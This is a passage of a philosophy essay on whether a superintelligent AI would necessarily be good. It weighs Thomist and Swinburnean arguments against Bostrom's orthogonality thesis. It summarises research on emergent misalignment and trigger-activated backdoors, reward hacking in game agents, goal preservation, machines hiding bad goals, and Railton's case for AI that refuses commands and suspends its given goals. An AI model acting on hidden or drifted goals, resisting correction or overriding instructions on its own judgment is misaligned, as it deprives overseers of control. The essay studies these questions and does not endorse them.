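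Swinburne replies that the same general principles bind every agent but apply differently according to its power, knowledge and responsibility. Parents have limited duties to their children, whereas God, who keeps everyone in existence, has larger duties and also more rights. He may impose serious suffering on people for the sake of a greater good, provided that their lives are good on balance. On Swinburne's view, a superintelligence would not have this right, because it would not keep us in existence from moment to moment.

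Swinburne also says that "morally good" gets part of its meaning from examples such as promoting the well-being of rational creatures, so a being indifferent to their well-being could not count as morally good. But in *The Coherence of Theism* he declined to define morality by well-being, because someone could then say without obvious contradiction that the morally best act was not the best overall. Defining morality as whatever there is most reason to do leaves open whether it protects human beings, while defining it as promoting well-being leaves open whether a perfectly free agent would follow it. Premise 6 requires both that morality protects human beings and that a superintelligence would follow it, and no definition can guarantee both.

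### Why Aquinas thinks God is good

Aquinas agrees that God cannot do wrong but gives a different explanation. Swinburne's God does right because he knows what is best and nothing distracts him from it. For Aquinas, God's will is the same as God's being, and God's being is goodness itself, so God does not have to match his will to a good outside him. In a passage Mawson quotes, Aquinas also says that to be able to sin is to be able to fall short, which an omnipotent being cannot do.

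In *Is Swinburne's God as Simple as Possible?*, Gasparov (2022) takes Swinburne to hold that God is good because he is immune to irrational motives. According to Swinburne's *Response*, Gasparov prefers the Thomist God, partly because a capacity for evil that God can never use seems needlessly complicated. Swinburne objects that a God identical with his own activity could not have done anything else, and so would not be free.

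Aquinas's explanation does not extend to machines, because he thinks that no creature's will is the same as its being, and learning more would not change that. Swinburne's argument is more promising for the Thomist, because a creature might have some degree of knowledge and freedom from interference.

### From God to a superintelligence

A superintelligence would not be omniscient or perfectly free. Training would probably implant desires it had not chosen, and Swinburne counts such desires as non-rational influences. He accepts that it is incoherent to suppose that a free agent under such influences is made so that it always chooses the good. His conclusion about omniscient, perfectly free agents therefore does not cover any machine engineers are likely to build, though a similar conclusion might still hold.

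Discussions of this possibility are mostly implicit. *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2024 conference paper, links superintelligence with omniscience, but its main purpose is to explain AI safety in theological terms to a wider audience. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog comes closer to Swinburne's reasoning without mentioning God. The blogger claims that a fully rational person would start to care about future Tuesdays, assuming, as Swinburne does, that only something non-rational could prevent it.

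A defender might say that a machine needs to be free only of causes that pull against its judgement, not of all causes. If engineers built a machine whose judgement of what was best always determined its actions, it would behave like Swinburne's ideal agent, even if he would not call it free. But it would follow its judgement because they designed it to, not because of what it knew.

### One fixed desire

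Suppose a machine manages a region's water supply. It knows almost everything, including what is right, but training has left it with a fixed desire to keep the reservoir full. For each option, add the value that the machine thinks it has to the strength of the desire's pull towards it, and suppose that the machine chooses the option with the highest total. In symbols, it chooses the option *a* that maximises

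*V(a) + E(a) + D(a)*,

where *V* is the option's true value, *E* is the machine's error about that value, and *D* is the pull of the desire.

During a drought, releasing water to a town is 10 units better than holding it back, but the machine's desire to hold it back has a strength of 12. At first the machine is unsure whether the difference in value is 5 units or 15. It then studies the town and learns that the difference is exactly 10. It still holds the water back, even though it knows that releasing it is better, because the desire is stronger than the difference in value. Learning more brings *E* closer to zero, so the machine's choices come closer to maximising *V + D*, which may be far from maximising *V*.

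More knowledge could also make the machine's conduct worse. Suppose it discovers how to lock the gates for good and keep everyone away from them. This is 300 units worse than releasing the water, but the desire pulls towards it with a strength of 500, because the reservoir would never be empty again, so the machine locks the gates. Before this discovery, the worst thing it could think of doing was to hold back water for one season.

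Swinburne's view that people have stronger motives to do better acts suggests a reply. If the pull of the desire never exceeded 12, the machine would go wrong only when little was at stake, so near-perfect freedom could bring near-perfect goodness. But this depends on the desire staying weak compared with the machine's concern for what is best, and Swinburne's argument gives no reason to expect that learning more would weaken the desire. He also thinks that wanting something gives a person some reason to pursue it, so the machine could count its desire as a reason for keeping the reservoir full.

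### One false belief

Suppose the machine is perfectly free and nearly omniscient, but believes that human suffering does not matter. It would act on this belief without hesitation. People who hold cruel principles sometimes fail to act on them because they feel pity or disgust. If those feelings are non-rational influences, a perfectly free agent would not have them, so its freedom would make the false belief more dangerous.

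A defender could say that a mind that knew nearly everything else would discover the mistake. But like the paperclip maximizer's errors about morality, this mistake would not interfere with the machine's plans.

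## Artifacts and ends imposed by their makers

Training left the machine that guarded the reservoir with a desire it had not chosen. Most Thomists would say that it had no desires, because it is an artifact, and artifacts have neither intellect nor will. If they are right, premise 1 is false and the convergence argument does not apply to machines. But their reasons also imply that a machine's abilities do not limit its ends, which is close to what Bostrom claims.

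### Natural things and made things

In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes things that exist by nature from things that have some other cause. Animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire have a source of movement and rest within themselves. A bed or a coat, considered as a product of skill, has "no innate impulse to change". A bed pushed out of a window falls because it is wooden, not because it is a bed. Aristotle adds that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed.

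Thomists explain the difference in terms of form. An oak's form makes its matter into a single thing of a certain kind, with a good of its own, so it does well when it puts down roots and grows. A bed's form is only an arrangement that a carpenter gives to wood, which already has a nature. Nothing is good for the bed except in relation to the people who want to sleep on it. On this view a computer is like the bed, because engineers arrange silicon and copper, which already have natures, so that their ordinary behaviour serves a human purpose.

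Knowing that people made something does not settle what kind of thing it is. Water that a chemist makes is still water. Breeders shaped the sheepdog for their own purposes, but it has ends of its own, such as eating and raising puppies. Training an AI model is a little like breeding, since engineers select for results without specifying the inner workings. So a Thomist has to show that a trained model has no nature of its own, not just that people made it.

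In *La superinteligencia y el Verbo*, Pakaluk (2026) argues that there is no single machine that could be thinking. One request may go to a computer in Virginia and the next to one in Oregon. The two computers share a pattern of numerical weights, which can do nothing by itself. This is a good reason to deny that today's language models are substances, but it would not apply to a model that ran permanently on one robot.

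In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues from biology that AI systems have no goals of their own and pursue only goals that users give them. Organisms constantly produce and repair their own parts, and die if they stop. An AI system doesn't maintain itself in this way. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. His test of self-maintenance resembles Aristotle's inner source of change, but a machine could in principle pass it, and he says only that nobody is yet ready to build one. For Aquinas, even a self-repairing machine that counted as alive would be no more than an animal, because no bodily process can produce an intellect.

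### The Thomist route to orthogonality

Aquinas mentions machines while asking whether animals make choices. A hound chasing a stag comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. In the New Advent translation of the *Summa*, Aquinas answers that an arrow also flies straight at its target as though it had reason to direct its course, and that the same is true of "clocks and all engines put together by the art of man". On this account, the reason belongs to the archer and the clockmaker, so a machine's clever behaviour is evidence of its maker's intelligence rather than its own.

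Aquinas allows a loose sense in which things without reason intend ends. According to the CCEL text of the *Summa*, to intend is to tend towards something, which both a mover and the thing it moves do. An arrow therefore intends its target in the sense that the archer sends it there. Strictly speaking, intending means ordering something to an end, which only a being with reason can do. A paperclip maximizer without an intellect would intend paperclips only in the loose sense.

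For Aquinas, the will is drawn to the good because the intellect grasps goodness in general. An artifact has no intellect, and so no will that could be drawn to the good. Its ends come from outside and can be whatever its design gives it. A better bow helps an archer shoot a target or a neighbour. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion, the orthogonality thesis, by defining intelligence as skill, whereas the Thomist reaches it by denying that a machine has anything more than skill.

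Aquinas says that natural things are to God's art as artificial things are to human art. If so, an oak's end comes from outside it, as a clock's does. But God gives the oak an end by giving it a nature, so the end becomes the oak's own, whereas a clockmaker can only arrange things that already have natures.

The Thomist's conclusion is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only artifacts. A being with a true intellect, such as an angel, would still want happiness by nature. Dung similarly suggests, without relying on Aquinas, that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems even if they are not independent in human beings.

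### Purposes of their own

An essay in Public Discourse (2024) applies Aquinas's theory of mind to language models. The writer had taught a seminar on Aquinas's angels, partly to avoid the prejudice that only creatures like us can have minds. Angels have no bodies, so a theory of mind that includes them does not depend on human biology. On the writer's reading of Aquinas, a mind is free from material limits in two ways. Its intellect can grasp the natures of things, and its will can direct its own activity. The writer adds that every mind has a will, which is premise 2.

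According to the essay, language models fail on both counts. They recombine human descriptions of the world without trying to understand it, and their output is no more their own thought than an echo in a cave is the speech of rocks. They also have "no purposes of [their] own". Artifacts and social institutions have purposes but are not purposive, because they do not set their own goals. The writer notes that we rarely credit saucepans with intelligence, and thinks people make this mistake about language models because the mechanism is hidden.

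Aquinas thinks nature gives everyone the same last end, so receiving an end from elsewhere doesn't by itself distinguish artifacts from people. A better distinction is that people pursue their last end through an understanding of what is good, and so can ask where it is to be found, while an artifact such as a saucepan can't question its purpose.

The writer concludes that the problems with AI come from a largely deregulated industry rather than from any difficulty with "alignment", the task of giving AI systems the aims their makers want. This does not follow from the claim that models have no purposes of their own. A company, one of the social institutions the writer also uses as an example, has no will, yet it can keep polluting a river for years while its employees come and go.

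*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, also separates human intelligence from what machines do. It says that "intelligence" in AI means performing tasks, while in human beings it belongs to the whole person. It quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a technical choice using fixed criteria or statistical inference, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. According to the note, only the human being is "truly a moral agent". The note does not limit this claim to the present, but it does say that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which seems to leave open whether future AI could.

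The note says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned to them. It also says that people may lose some of their control as systems learn more independently, and asks how to ensure that these systems work for people's good and not against them. A system's makers can assign its goal and still lose some control over it if it pursues that goal in ways they would reject.

### The planet of the snakes

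Mullins (2025), in *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*, argues that a machine without reason could destroy us. Mullins holds that human beings are rational only because God gives them a share in his own being, so reason can neither evolve in a machine nor be programmed into one. Mullins also argues that domination doesn't require self-awareness, and so rejects the view that machines could have no drive to dominate because they lack self-awareness.

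Mullins imagines a planet where snakes have evolved abilities observed in various animals on Earth. The snakes live in castes, post lookouts and recognise particular people. They make lizards and insects build their burrows, and later eat them. When they hunt, some drive out the prey while others wait in ambush. The last human there died several thousand years ago. The snakes act only on appetites for what their senses present as pleasant or painful, which experience and evolution have refined. Mullins thinks that sensors and learning algorithms could serve the same function in a machine. The machine would need only the abilities of a predatory animal to be a threat, which is a much lower threshold than reason.

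The story assumes part of what Mullins wants to show, because he stipulates that animals without reason could outwit people. A Thomist who thinks power on this scale requires an intellect would say such snakes are impossible. But machines have an advantage over the snakes, since they can learn from what people have written about hunting, war and deception.

The comparison is weaker on motives. The snakes kill because evolution gave them appetites that conflict with human survival. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen argues that the desire to dominate comes from competition for resources among evolving organisms, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. He expects them to flatter us rather than try to rule us. Mullins needs another source of conflict, and he mentions flawed objectives, goals that drift, and systems that pursue a stand-in for what their designers wanted.

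His remedy is to train developers and policymakers in justice, which he sees as a virtue of the will that brings respect for other people into every choice. He wants monitoring and legislation to support this training. The remedy fits the theory, because if a machine's ends come from its makers, their character matters a great deal. But it does not protect us from ends that the makers did not choose.

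### Ends that nobody intended

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what a system does, and training adjusts the system to score higher. Dung argues that engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximize something as simple as a video game score. If a system's goal is whatever its behaviour aims at, the reward function seems to determine the goal, while skill is how well the system achieves it.

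The same method can produce ends that nobody wanted. Dung describes game-playing systems that collected points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. The designers wanted a good player and used points to measure good play.

The system's circling is a problem for the claim that an artifact's ends come from its makers, because its end seems to have come from the training process, which is outside the system but has no intentions. A Thomist could reply that the circling is a malfunction, and that the system is still for playing the game, just as a clock that runs fast is still for telling the time. But unlike the clock, the system has become excellent at doing something else.

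The Thomist argument for orthogonality still holds after this change, since nothing in the system is naturally drawn to the good. But the change undermines the claim in *Antiqua et Nova* that machines ultimately pursue goals people have assigned. It also limits what Mullins's remedy can do, because a just programmer could make the same mistake with the score as an unjust one.

Dung acknowledges that a system may not learn from a reward function that gives points too rarely. He also leaves open whether the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have could come from an equally wide variety of reward functions. If only some kinds of training produce those abilities, the same training might restrict the goals. The argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways, and some philosophers deny that a system trained only on examples can have goals at all. This matters for language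 models, which acquire most of their knowledge by predicting human text, before any reinforcement learning.

### One bad habit

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for computer code with code that has a security flaw, and does not mention the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In some it said that AI should enslave human beings, and in others it gave harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the team reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

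In one comparison, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user explained that it was for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become misaligned, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change. The misalignment seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the first set put people at risk without telling them.

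The team also trained models to write flawed code only when a request contained a particular marker. These models gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and behaved normally when it was not. This is the strongest evidence here that conduct can vary independently of knowledge. Each model's weights were the same in both cases, so it still contained the knowledge that enslaving people is wrong, but the marker changed whether its answers reflected that knowledge.

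The experiments do not show that the models had final goals. Answering one time in five that AI should rule human beings is not the same as working towards that, and most of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. The models were also far less capable than a superintelligence would be. But anyone who thinks that learning more about morality makes a system reliably good has to explain why 6,000 pieces of bad code changed a model so much when it had already been trained on so much writing about right and wrong.

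The results also complicate Dung's picture, because the training examples concerned only code but the change went far beyond it. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* and identified a pattern of internal activity that went with misaligned answers in one model. Removing this pattern from models trained on other kinds of harmful data also reduced their misaligned answers, which suggests that different kinds of bad behaviour have a common basis inside the models.

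### Values learned with language

Although Heylighen agrees with the Thomists that AI systems have no ends of their own, he denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. His theoretical argument starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining every possibility. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all to find the best, so any real intelligence must ignore nearly every possibility. Heylighen thinks it uses values to decide what to ignore.

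Language models solve the problem by predicting which words would plausibly come next, based on what people have written. Since most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, the models learn human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen gives the example of the sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with something like "morally wrong". He concludes that language models give ethical answers by default, and that the main task is to ensure they apply these values intelligently.

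The frame problem shows at most that an intelligent system needs some way of telling what matters. A swindler's priorities do this as well as a doctor's, since they lead him to notice which widow has savings. The sentence about killing is also weak evidence, because a model could complete it correctly just by knowing what people say. The models that Betley and colleagues trained had learned from the same kind of writing, and a little more training changed their answers.

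Heylighen's argument is more convincing as a claim about what is likely. If a system becomes intelligent by learning from human writing, it will probably start with something close to ordinary human values. A paperclip maximizer would then be a less likely result of this method than Bostrom's account of possible minds suggests, but it would still be possible, and later training might remove the starting values.

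Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, provide some evidence that language models do not keep values separate from other things they learn. They wrote 17 sentences describing acts that ranged from very wrong to very good, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. Human ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in several models the two were linked. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

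The team found a similar effect with prices. They added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, and asked the models to rate the sentence's economic value. The same model's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at 0.3 or less with the object's real price. Large commercial models did not confuse the different kinds of value, though some of their smaller versions did.

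The overlap was already there in models that had only learned to predict text, before developers trained them to be helpful. This fits Heylighen's view that language models pick up values along with language. But the values interfered with at least some of the models' other judgements. When Cho and colleagues reversed the internal activity that tracked morality in Qwen2.5 7B, the model became worse at rating morality and better at rating grammar and prices.

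These were ratings of sentences, not goals, so the study gives little direct evidence about what a model would pursue. But Cho and colleagues suggest that their findings might explain the results of Betley and colleagues. If a model represents different kinds of badness in similar ways, training it to do one bad thing could push it towards others. They plan to test this. If they are right, a language model's ends may vary independently of its abilities but not of one another, and engineers who gave a model one bad end might unintentionally give it several more.

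## The charge that the argument begs the question or misses the risk

After a little training on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes recommended enslaving human beings. A Thomist can reply that the model has no intellect, so its answers do not count against the convergence argument. But if Thomists say this about every machine that behaves badly, no machine could ever be a counterexample, and critics can fairly suspect that the argument avoids refutation only by excluding the machines people worry about.

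### The dilemma

Whether the suspicion is fair depends on what "intellect" means. If being drawn to the good is part of the meaning, then whatever has an intellect wants the good by definition, and Aquinas's argument for that claim is unnecessary. Premise 1 then amounts to the claim that every superintelligence is drawn to the good, which is most of what the argument was meant to establish. If the Thomist drops premise 1, the conclusion covers only machines that are already drawn to the good and leaves out powerful systems that are not.

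Someone could similarly define a doctor as a person who heals, and conclude that no doctor would poison a patient. A man with a medical licence who poisons people would then not be a doctor, but patients would still need protection from him.

Suppose instead that "intellect" means instrumental intelligence. Premise 1 becomes easy, because a superintelligence has this kind of intelligence by Bostrom's definition. But the next four premises lose their support:

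- Aquinas derives the will from a grasp of goodness in general (premise 2), and a planner can rank its options by a score without any such grasp.
- Defenders of the guise of the good argue from how people make sense of their own actions (premise 3). A planner need not see its goal as anything more than a target.
- Better planning brings better knowledge of whatever affects the plan, and the truth about what is good may not affect it (premise 4).
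- A planner follows its judgement about what serves its goal, which is a judgement about means and not about what is best (premise 5).

Aquinas would refuse the choice. His definition of the intellect does not mention the good, and he argues separately that anything with an intellect has a will. A person can understand that definition and still doubt premise 2, so his conclusion is not true by definition and his argument is not circular. But a milder form of the difficulty remains, because the more the word "intellect" includes, the better the support for premises 2 to 5 and the harder it is to show that a machine would need an intellect to be powerful.

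Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that any agent that fully comprehends them is bound to be motivated by them. Even so, he says, an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality and lack "some faculty required for the full comprehension of the objective moral facts". A colour-blind chemist can't see whether two paints match, but with the right instrument she can predict which pairs customers will return as mismatched. Similarly, a system without the moral faculty might predict very accurately which acts people will call cruel.

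Bostrom does not prove that such a system could exist, and a Thomist may still argue that nothing could plan at that level without a true intellect. But more evidence that true intellects want the good would not count against Bostrom's thesis, because he already allows for that.

### The same charge against Bostrom

The case for worrying about superintelligence may also rely on a word that changes its meaning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard case to two claims:

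- People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon accept both claims but deny that they show superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, because they think the claims are true of different kinds of intelligence. Bostrom explains superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and reasoning about which goals to have is one of those domains. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is plausible for instrumental intelligence. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis holds only for that part, so the conclusion does not follow.

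They then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They find the orthogonality thesis doubtful if both claims concern general intelligence, because people can reconsider their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor use of a life. They see no reason why a more able mind could not do the same.

If both claims concern instrumental intelligence, the danger looks doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon discuss an example from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a computer with the goal of maximizing its chess performance works out that it needs a secure supply of electricity. It might conclude that the safest course was to kill everyone. To reach that conclusion, it must consider more than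 chess moves. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider so much more would not also consider whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, enormously capable Go program. On the standard picture, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But it apparently can't work out that promises are worth keeping, or that some things matter more than Go. They find the line between these two kinds of thought arbitrary.

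They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison supports their opponents' case better than their own. The general has a much wider view than the soldier, but she judges each battle by what it contributes to the war. She could be brilliant at this without ever asking whether the war was just, and if she did ask, she might go on fighting anyway.

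### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He agrees that a superintelligence could by definition reason about ethics better than people can. But he thinks it would judge any proposed goal by the one it already had, and so would rarely change goals.

He says the complaint that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program could mean two things. The program might be unable to consider whether promises are worth keeping, or it might consider the question and not conclude that they are. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can. But more intelligence does not make every conclusion easier to reach, because an intelligent mind avoids false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program measures value only by games won, then "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal"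 is false by its measure, and good reasoning keeps the program from accepting it.

Someone could define "negative utility" independently of the program's goal, for example as more violations of the Ten Commandments. Häggström thinks the program could then see that killing everyone would have negative utility and not care.

He is right that being able to reflect on a goal is different from being disposed to give it up. People sometimes revise their goals, which shows that some general intelligences do so, but not that all would. The standard case can therefore use "general intelligence" in both claims without contradiction. Whether the orthogonality thesis is true of general intelligence remains in dispute.

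Häggström is less convincing on that question. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. But an ability can do more than serve a goal. A judge's sense of fairness may help her career, but it may also lead her to a verdict that ends it. His treatment of the Ten Commandments shows that a machine could be indifferent to any particular standard. The Thomist claims that the good is not one more such standard, because every will already seeks it. Häggström assumes that a machine's ultimate measure of value is whatever goal it happens to have, and a Thomist denies this of anything with a will.

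He also relies on the idea that an intelligent machine would protect its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires this. In their view, an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it still has.

One critic, in an online discussion of the paper, tests this with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. If she does not press it, the wall never turns blue, but by the second day she no longer wants it to. Southan and his colleagues would say that she is never irrational. The critic replies that she is irrational on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and gives up a necessary means of getting one.

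The critic seems right about Marian if she cares on the first day about how the wall ends up. Another participant observes that a machine will protect its present goal if it scores the whole future by that goal, but has no reason to if it scores each moment by whatever goal it will have then. In the second case, it might even prefer to switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Southan allows that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. So whether a machine would protect its goal depends on how it values the future, which intelligence alone does not determine.

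This weakens Häggström's reply but gives the Thomist little support, because a machine that did not mind losing its interest in paperclips would have no more reason to pursue justice than to make thumbtacks.

The case for AI risk needs a weaker conclusion than the case against it, however, because, as Häggström points out, a risk is only a probability that something will go wrong. He doubts that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them, but he thinks a reasonable person should give this some probability between zero and one. That lowers the risk from AI without removing it, and he adds that he does not consider the remaining risk negligible. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent, for reasons he gives elsewhere.

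*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis with similar modesty. Making a system very good at finding means to ends "doesn't guarantee" that it will value human welfare, or anything else in particular. The convergence argument has to establish such a guarantee, or something close to one. Uncertainty about what "intelligence" means therefore weakens a proof that machines would be safe more than it weakens a warning that they might not be. Müller and Cannon do not offer such a proof. They expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and they admit that the standard case may be sound.

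### Whether great ability requires moral responsiveness

An intellectualist could escape the dilemma by showing that the intelligence which makes a machine powerful also makes it care about others. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness. If so, engineers could not remove a machine's moral responsiveness without seriously impairing its general problem-solving ability.

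Much of his evidence comes from child development. He argues that infants learn by predicting what will happen next, and that the most important things for them to predict are other people. To predict people well, they have to represent what others want and believe, not only what they want themselves. They also have to trust people before they have proof that people are reliable, because an infant who waited for proof would never learn whom to trust. In their second year, children try to help adults, even strangers, who are struggling with a task. At three or four, they resist rules from authority figures if they think the rules are harmful or unfair.

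Railton reports that human two-year-olds are about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems on their own. Children then pull far ahead by sharing tasks, rewards and language. He concludes that the ability to cooperate is a basic faculty of learning, alongside perception and memory.

Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to misjudge what their actions will lead to. Some studies found that they had lower general mental ability. But a single impairment could cause both the moral and the intellectual deficits, so this is weak evidence that one requires the other. Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities may be quite intelligent and successful, but replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building one and keeping it going. A machine that learned from everything people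 had written would begin with the results of such a community, and might not need to build another.

Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys. About 80 per cent would divert a trolley from five workers onto one, but about 75 per cent would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. He then asked how they would feel about a roommate who had done these things. Most said that diverting the trolley would not change their trust in the roommate, while 70 to 80 per cent said that the push would reduce it. Railton, who calls these polls only suggestive, infers that moral intuitions draw on a general ability to model what other people are like. That would explain why an able mind might make good moral judgments, but such a mind could still be untrustworthy, since a swindler also needs to know whom people trust and why.

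Language models fit part of the hypothesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that they consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and warns against assuming without argument that a superintelligence would have only a primitive grasp of morality or of its instructions. This supports premise 4 more than premise 5. Dung objects to Railton on similar grounds, arguing that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care what it ought to do.

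Dung's objection is somewhat hasty, because Railton writes about more than knowledge. He defines ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them, and the cooperativeness he finds in infants includes wanting to help. Dung says that anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis must show that certain abilities can't develop without certain final goals, and Railton's account of learning is at least a start on that.

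It is harder to say whether the cooperation would outlast the need for it. Infants depend completely on other people, and adults still depend on them a good deal. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that human beings are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", but this gives machines a reason to cooperate only while people have something to contribute. He places more weight on letting machines "grow up socially", as partners in learning, and says we can only speculate about the result.

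An intellectualist who relies on Railton escapes the dilemma. "Intelligence" means open-ended problem-solving throughout, so the conclusion doesn't hold by definition, and it concerns the kind of power that worries people. But the intellectualist has to give up the claim that any intellect, by its nature, wants the good, and is left with an empirical hypothesis about what engineers can build, which may be false. Dung notes that this hypothesis is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that a superintelligence without moral responsiveness would be unlikely rather than impossible.

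Railton does not use his hypothesis to forecast what a superintelligence would do. His main concern is with the partially intelligent systems that people already use, according to Kiener's *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, a report on a later lecture series.

### An argument only about true intellects

A Thomist can instead say that the convergence argument is about true intellects and does not predict how machines will behave. This reply fits Costa's view that no machine can have an intellect, and it fits Aquinas, who was writing about human beings, angels and God.

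A Thomist who says this accepts that the argument does not cover powerful systems without an intellect. It does not beg the question, provided that the will follows from Aquinas's definition of intellect by a real argument. It does miss the risk, but the Thomist can reply that it was not meant to assess the risk. The drawback is that Aquinas and Bostrom no longer contradict each other, since Bostrom's thesis concerns skill in planning. The Thomist can oppose only a bolder thesis, that a mind which truly understood things could have any final goal. Even then, the Thomist has to defend premises 4 and 5 against the objections from malice, the fallen angels and Scotus.

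People may still take the argument as a prediction about how intelligent machines will behave. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, found that people tend to infer that an intelligent machine is both competent and motivated to act morally. They warn that this may distort how the public understands AI safety. Someone who already makes this inference could easily take "a true intellect would want the good" as support for it, and trust a clever machine that Thomists say has no intellect.

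### A description of a safe mind

The argument might also be useful as a description of what to build. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, a mind of the kind Aquinas describes can find out that its particular aims are mistaken and change them. Engineers who built such a mind would not have to specify every value correctly in advance.

A Thomist who recommends this has conceded the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom understands it, because a safe mind is then only one of many possible minds and someone has to aim for it. The concession also answers the dilemma. The definition can include being drawn to the good because it now specifies a target, and the Thomist is not claiming that every superintelligence would meet it.

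Railton recommends something similar without relying on the metaphysics. He wants machines that can refuse some commands, that are somewhat uncertain about the goals they are given, and that suspend those goals when evidence of harm accumulates. He accepts that giving a highly capable machine this much autonomy is dangerous, but thinks it more dangerous to build one that can't question its goals at all. A machine built this way could reject bad instructions, but it could also reject good ones by mistake.

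Whether a mind drawn to the good would be safe for us also depends on premise 6. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, is the true morality. A machine that knew this and acted on it would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at that, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would convert the other galaxies. Aquinas would reject hedonism, but then the safety of the mind he describes depends on his account of the good as well as his account of the will.

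Engineers would also have to check that they had succeeded. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that even current systems are hard to interpret, and that a machine with bad goals may have reason to hide them.
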